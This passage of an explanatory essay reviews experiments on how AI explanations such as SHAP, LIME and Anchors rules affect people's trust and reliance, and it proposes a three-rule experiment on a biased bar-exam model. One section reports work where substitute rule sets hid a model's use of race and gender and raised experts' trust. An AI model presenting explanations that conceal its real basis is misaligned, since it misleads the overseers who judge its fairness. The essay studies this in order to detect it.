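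Collins is right that these experiments don't establish a bias. The wheel experiment is different, because nobody had reason to think the wheel's number was informative about the United Nations. Research on AI could replicate this feature by including a group that sees answers labelled as random. If people in that group moved towards those answers, it could not be because they believed the source was accurate.

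Collins also argues that people more often give an AI too little weight than too much. In most statistical tasks like this one, the AI is more accurate than the person, and people often make its estimates worse by changing them. Giving the AI's answer more weight would then improve their results, even if they did so because of anchoring.

### First impressions of the system

People also form beliefs about an AI's accuracy from the answers they see first. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), students used an AI to search 30 cooking videos and check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the AI recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. Some students saw the AI's strengths first, and others saw its weaknesses first.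 About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the relevant parts of each video and what the AI had detected there.

Among the 110 students in the analysis, those who saw the AI's weaknesses first made fewer errors over the whole task (p ≈ .01). They also underestimated how well the AI recognised the things it was good at. Explanations did not significantly change the number of errors, and there was no sign that they weakened the effect of order.

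Explanations did affect confidence. When students predicted what the AI would find in a picture, they were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, but those who had seen explanations were more confident (p ≈ .045). They had also run fewer searches for each rule. They may have felt less need to check, or the explanations may have made some searches unnecessary.

Nourani and colleagues describe the effect of order as anchoring, but forming a first impression of a system differs from seeing an answer first. Early successes are evidence of accuracy, even if people give them too much weight later. Tiredness could also have contributed, since students who saw the system's strengths first reached the error-prone rules last. An experiment that compares answers with and without explanations should present right and wrong answers in the same order to both groups, or randomise the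 order for everyone. Otherwise, a chance run of correct answers at the start could look like an effect of the explanations.

### Asking for the user's own answer first

Researchers can show the AI's answer at once, as most chatbots do, or ask users for their own answer first. Schultze (2015) describes the second procedure as the usual way to study advice-taking. When the answer is a number, it gives researchers the two estimates they need to calculate the weight of advice:

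weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The measure is undefined if the user's first guess equals the advice, and unstable if the two are close. For example, a traveller who guesses that renewing a passport takes 7 days and then reads a chatbot's estimate of 6 will have a weight of either 0 or 1 if they answer in whole days.

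Giving the AI's answer a high weight can be correct. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, explains that to combine estimates optimally, people should give an adviser at least as much weight as themselves if the adviser is at least as accurate. If the errors are independent and neither side tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the AI's answer is the variance of the user's errors divided by the sum of the user's and the AI's error variances. An AI whose errors are typically half the size of the user's has a quarter of the variance, so the best weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. People usually give good advice less weight than they should, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. In this case, an explanation that raised the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would improve estimates, even if it persuaded people only because it was long.

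Asking people to answer first also gives them an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate either 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 or the same numbers multiplied in reverse order. The median estimates were 512 and 2,250, far below the correct answer of 40,320, probably because students worked out the first few steps and did not adjust far enough from the result. A traveller who has already guessed that a renewal takes 10 days may also stay too close to that figure, so asking first could understate how strongly an AI's answer influences people who see it immediately.

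When people see the AI's answer before estimating, they have no first estimate of their own, so researchers can use the average from a group with no AI instead. Suppose that group expects a renewal to take 10 days on average, and a chatbot estimates 6. If people who see the chatbot's estimate first average 7 days, its weight is (7 − 10) ÷ (6 − 10), or 0.75. If people who guess first move from an average of 10 days to 8, the weight is 0.5. Testing both orders, each with and without explanations, would show whether the explanation's effect also depends on the order.

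For yes-or-no questions, having people answer before they see the AI's prediction shows who already agreed with it. In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Yao (2026) had 70 people judge 25 short news items as true or fake, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. When the prediction was wrong, people's final answers matched it 60.7% of the time if they saw only the prediction and a probability score, and 61.4% if they also saw words highlighted with SHAP, a difference of one answer in 140.

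About 29% of the answers in the group without highlights matched the wrong prediction from the start, so the AI could not have caused that agreement. People switched to the wrong prediction in 32.1% of cases without highlights and 32.9% with them. When people saw no AI prediction, they changed their answer only 3.1% of the time, so second thoughts alone explain little of the switching. The highlights seem to have added almost nothing, but the estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 1.04, 95% interval 0.72 to 1.50). Highlighted words also give readers little information about whether a news story is true. In Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment on health claims, by contrast, ChatGPT's written arguments shifted people's views more than a verdict alone did.

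### What a bare answer cannot separate

Comparing answers with and without explanations shows how much an explanation adds, but not why. In the invented example with four groups, the explanation added 13 points, and any of the five accounts could be the reason.

Deference, confirmation bias and reluctance to check also affect the bare-answer group's figures. If an explanation added only two points, authority could still be the main reason people accept the AI's answers, because most of authority's effect might occur before they read any reasons. Researchers have to keep the answer the same and change what accompanies it to find out which feature of an explanation causes the added increase.

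## Short if-then rules (Anchors) as a condition that separates the accounts

An Anchors rule is a short if-then statement about a single AI prediction. It "anchors" the prediction because, as long as the rule's conditions are met, changing anything else about the case almost never changes the model's answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced the method in *Anchors*, two years after publishing LIME. Their first example is a model that judges the tone of reviews. The model calls "This movie is not bad" positive, and the rule is that if a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", the model calls it positive.

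Researchers could use short if-then rules to help find out why explanations raise trust. They can write two rules of the same length, only one of which reveals a flaw in the model, and then hide that rule among other material.

### How the method finds a rule

Ribeiro and colleagues judge a rule by two numbers. Precision is how often the model gives the same answer when the rule's conditions hold, and coverage is how often they hold. For a rule A that explains the model's answer f(x) to a case x, and for other cases z:

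precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that A holds for z)

coverage(A) = P(A holds for z)

The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is very likely above a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%.

For example, suppose the racially biased bar-exam model predicts that a Black man in the lower half of his class will fail. The table below uses invented data for 1,000 candidates, 30 of whom are Black men.

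| Conditions in the rule | Candidates who meet them | Predicted to fail | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 100% |
| Male | 500 | 30 | 6% | 50% |
| Black | 60 | 30 | 50% | 6% |
| Black and male | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3% |
| Black, male and in the lower half of the class | 15 | 15 | 100% | 1.5% |

The search starts with no conditions and tries adding each fact about the candidate. To estimate a rule's precision, it keeps the rule's conditions fixed, fills in everything else from other records and checks how often the model still predicts a fail. It then adds conditions to the most promising rules. Here it would choose "If the candidate is Black and male, the model predicts a fail", because the longer rule is no more precise and applies to fewer people.

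Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar rule in a model of reoffending. The model predicted that a man would be rearrested if he was Black and unmarried, had one to five prior offences and had not committed a crime against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

A rule's precision measures how often the model makes the same prediction when the rule applies, not how often that prediction is correct. More Black men in the bar-exam records passed than failed, so the rule in the example could have 100% precision even though most of the predictions it covers are wrong. A user who sees "precision: 100%" might easily take it as a sign that the prediction is right.

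A true rule can also mislead. The model in the example predicts a pass for 97% of candidates, so almost any rule that predicts a pass would meet the 95% threshold, even one based on something the model ignores, such as the region where the candidate studied. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by training their models on data with equal numbers of each outcome.

The rules aren't always short. A rule can need many conditions when almost any change to the case would alter the prediction, and one rule in the paper has nine. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high, and that it has to divide numbers such as grades into bands, which can create arbitrary cut-offs.

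### Whether Anchors rules help people decide

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students had to predict what a model would do in new cases, and to answer only if they were very confident. For a model that predicted income, their answers were right 100% of the time after they had seen one Anchors rule, 68.3% after one LIME explanation and 54.8% with no explanation. They were also more cautious with the rule, answering in 43.1% of cases compared with 89.2% for LIME. The advantage in accuracy did not hold on the same task when students saw a second explanation, with 87.4% of answers right for Anchors and 89.9% for LIME.

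Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, suggest that if-then rules work better than charts of feature weights because people can reason with them directly. If a rule holds and its conditions are met, the conclusion follows. This plausibly explains why the students did well. But the conclusion is only that the model will predict a fail, which users already know if they can see the prediction. To decide whether the prediction is right, they need to know whether the conditions are good grounds for it.

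Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested Anchors rules on decisions about people in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021). The 300 participants each judged 50 cases, predicting either whether somebody had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third had no AI, a third saw only the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an Anchors rule. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending.

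The rules made no significant difference. On the income task, people were more accurate with the AI's prediction than without it, but adding a rule did not improve their accuracy significantly (p = .28). On the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the rule improved accuracy. People who saw rules didn't follow the AI more often (p = .62) or feel more confident than people who saw only predictions. Ten of the 100 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with four of the 100 who also saw rules.

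This is evidence against the idea that people accept more answers whenever any reason comes with them. It fits the idea that longer explanations impress people, since these rules were short. But participants learned after every case whether they had been right, so they could judge the AI's reliability better from that feedback than from any rule. They also didn't take significantly longer to answer when they saw a rule, so they may have barely read it. Alufaisan and colleagues planned the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one.

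An earlier pilot study, *Minimalistic Explanations* (Schuessler and Weiß, 2019), used "anchor" in yet another sense, to mean a cut-out showing only the parts of a photograph that had led a person or an image-recognition model to label an everyday object. LIME picked the parts for the model, so these anchors were not if-then rules. The 20 participants could name the object from the cut-out 75.6% of the time when the label was right and 18.5% when it was wrong. The 15 who returned the questionnaire trusted the model much less when the label was wrong (2.17 compared with 3.89).

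This result may not show that even a tiny explanation can expose an error, because Schuessler and Weiß had marked the cut-outs that belonged to wrong labels before asking about trust. Participants could therefore have lowered their ratings without using the cut-outs. The study also had no group that saw only the label. The researchers suggested that later studies compare real explanations with placebo explanations and with simple statistics on the model's performance.

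### Anchors and four other tools on a biased loan model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* compared Anchors with four other tools on a model that recommended loans for far more men than women. Each of 438 participants saw seven loan decisions, all explained with the same type of display. One decision involved a man and a woman who differed only in gender, and only one of them got the loan.

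Besides LIME, Anchors and two versions of SHAP, the displays included ELI5 and ceteris-paribus (CP) profiles. ELI5 is a coloured table of how much each feature contributed. CP profiles are graphs of how the prediction would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. The results table gives average scores, and higher numbers mean better understanding of the model, more perceived bias and more trust.

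| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| CP profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). This link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how biased people thought the model was, which suggests that understanding lowered trust by revealing the bias.

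Anchors had the lowest score for understanding, the second-lowest for perceived bias and the second-highest for trust, so a short rule doesn't necessarily expose a flaw. This may be because a rule reveals bias only if it names the feature responsible, and for some decisions, conditions that didn't include the applicant's sex may have been sufficient. The score for understanding was low partly because the questions asked which feature mattered most and which ones counted for or against the applicant, which LIME shows directly and an Anchors rule doesn't. No group saw the decisions without an explanation, so we can't tell whether Anchors raised or lowered trust compared with giving none.

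The researchers then ran three experiments in which they changed one thing at a time:

- Adding explicit numbers to the CP profiles improved understanding by 0.68 standard deviations, raised perceived bias by 0.22 and lowered trust by 0.26.
- Replacing the biased model with a fairer one lowered perceived bias by 0.33 and raised trust by 0.44.
- Adding CP graphs to a display, instead of simplifying it, lowered perceived bias by 0.27 and raised trust by 0.20, although the model was the same and understanding hardly changed.

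The experiment with the fairer model is good evidence that people respond to what an explanation reveals, since they trusted the model more when it deserved more trust. People saw less bias when graphs were added, as we would expect if extra material hides flaws. The graphs could also have impressed people, but that alone would not explain this result.

### Three rules about the same prediction

Correll and colleagues did not use or propose an Anchors condition in the bar-exam experiment, although they call their model "a glorified if statement". They suggest that future work study how factors such as visual appeal and information about uncertainty affect trust.

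*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) is the closest precedent for a test with rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions out of if-then rules, some of which used race and gender. They then generated a second set of rules that imitated the model's predictions but replaced race and gender with acceptable features, such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they saw the second set as when they saw the model's actual rules.

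Because features are correlated, a rule about one feature can stand in for a rule about another and still match the model closely. A ratio comparing trust under two sets of rules can't show whether the acceptable rules raised trust or the rules about race lowered it. A comparison group that saw only the model's answers, without any rules, would distinguish between the two.

Researchers could also avoid using substitutes by giving the model two reasons for the same prediction. Suppose they change the bar-exam model so that it predicts a fail for every Black man and for everybody with grades in the bottom tenth. Two different rules are then true of a Black man with grades in the bottom tenth, both with 100% precision. Participants would judge predictions about such candidates, mixed in with others, after random assignment to one of four groups:

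- The bare-answer group sees the candidate's profile and the prediction.
- The exposed-rule group also reads: "If the candidate is Black and male, the model predicts a fail."
- The harmless-rule group reads instead: "If the candidate's grades are in the bottom tenth, the model predicts a fail."
- The buried-rule group reads the rule about race in the middle of a page of accurate but irrelevant charts and statistics.

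The researchers would have to choose the rules themselves, because the Anchors method selects the rule with the highest coverage. The rule about grades applies to 10% of candidates and the rule about race to about 3%, so the method would show the harmless rule and omit the one that reveals the bias.

### What each account predicts

The table shows how trust should differ from trust in the bare-answer group if each account were the whole story.

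| Account | Exposed rule | Harmless rule | Buried rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Complexity that impresses | No change | No change | Rises |
| Complexity that hides flaws | Falls | No change | No change |
| Confirmation bias | Rises or falls, depending on prior beliefs | Rises for people who already expected low grades to mean a fail | As for the exposed rule, if people find it |
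| Low motivation | Falls, because one line is easy to read | Rises when rewards are low | No fall when rewards are low, but a fall when they are high |
| Good reasons | Falls | Rises | Falls if people find the rule |

To test for confirmation bias, researchers would ask participants beforehand how likely they think various candidates are to pass. If the account is correct, the rule about race should reassure people who already expected Black men to fail and put off those who didn't. They should also ask participants what they think of each prediction before showing them the rule. In the loan experiment, people trusted the model much more if they thought it would give them a loan, or if they thought it would be right to refuse them one.

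The good-reasons account predicts a fall for the exposed rule only if race is a bad basis for the prediction, which isn't guaranteed with artificial data. Goyal and colleagues, for example, constructed their loan data so that women repaid late more often than men. Their explanations made decisions less fair but more accurate, so somebody who cared only about accuracy had a reason to go along with the bias. The bar-exam model avoids this problem if most of the Black men it predicts will fail actually passed. The researchers would need to check that this also holds for the candidates with low grades.

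Studies that use Anchors should measure reliance as well as stated trust, because Goyal and colleagues found that people could recognise a bias and still accept more of the biased decisions. The researchers suggest that explanations may help people rationalise an unfair prediction. Showing people the rule might therefore lower their trust ratings but leave their acceptance of the AI's decisions unchanged, or even raise it.

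It also matters which predictions people reject. Someone who understands the rule about race has good reason to doubt the model when it predicts that a Black man will fail, but less reason when it predicts that a white woman with good grades will pass. If people become more sceptical only of the doubtful predictions, discrimination (d') should improve. If they reject more predictions of every kind, the rule has mainly shifted acceptance towards caution.

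### Separating the flaw from length and format

Comparing a single short rule with the full display from the bar-exam experiment would not show why people trusted one more than the other. The rule is shorter, is a sentence instead of a set of charts, and makes the flaw visible, and any of these differences could lower trust.

Using three rules reduces this problem. The exposed and harmless rules have the same form and nearly the same length, so a difference in their effects should come from their content. The exposed and buried rules have the same content, so a difference in their effects should come from the surrounding material. That material could work by hiding the rule or by impressing people, and adding a group that sees the harmless rule buried in the same material would help separate these two explanations. The figures below are invented and give the share of wrong predictions that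 people accept, which is 50% in the bare-answer group.

| Rule | Shown alone | Buried in other material | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| About race | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| About grades | 60% | 66% | 6 points |

In this example, the rule about race lowers acceptance of wrong predictions by 20 points, and the material raises it by 20. The material also raises acceptance by six points when there is no flaw to hide. If it impresses people equally in both cases, the other 14 points come from hiding the rule. Without the additional group, researchers would see that people accept 50% of wrong predictions both with the buried rule and with no explanation, and might conclude that the whole display had no effect.

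Mentioning race could also lower trust for reasons other than the flaw. In the loan experiment, some participants thought even the fairer model was discriminatory because it listed sex and age among its features. Showing race and gender on every profile, including in the bare-answer group, would reduce this difference between the groups. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with a flaw unrelated to race, such as a model that fails everyone whose surname begins with a certain letter. If exposing that flaw also lowers trust, the effect doesn't depend on people's attitudes to race.

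### Where the predictions overlap

Under several accounts, the harmless rule should raise trust, so that result alone would do little to separate them. People might defer to a system that seems to know its subject, be glad that the rule confirmed their views about grades, feel less need to check, or reasonably treat low grades as evidence. A placebic rule would help, such as "If the candidate meets the criteria for a fail, the model predicts a fail." If it raised trust as much as the rule about grades, people could not be responding mainly to the evidence.

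Authority and good reasons can also both predict that the exposed rule will lower trust. The table assumes that any rule makes the model look more expert, but a model that fails every Black man may look incompetent, and people would then defer to it less. A fall in trust would therefore rule out only the version of the authority account that the table assumes. Labelling the source as an expert or a novice, as in the test for authority, would better separate deference from a response to the content.

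It is also hard to tell whether people miss the buried rule because they can't find it or because they don't try. If a larger reward makes them find it, they were probably already able to, which supports the low-motivation account. But a reward may also help people persist with a confusing page. If the reward makes no difference, it may have been too small. Researchers could ask participants at the end to state the model's rule, and pay a separate group only for finding it. If most of that group found it within a minute, the material would not be too complex for a motivated reader.

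The experiment would have to be much larger than the one with the bar-exam model, which had at most 28 people in each group. Explicit numbers lowered trust in the loan model by 0.26 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 230 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They would need about twice as many in each group to detect an equally large difference between the effects of burying the two rules.
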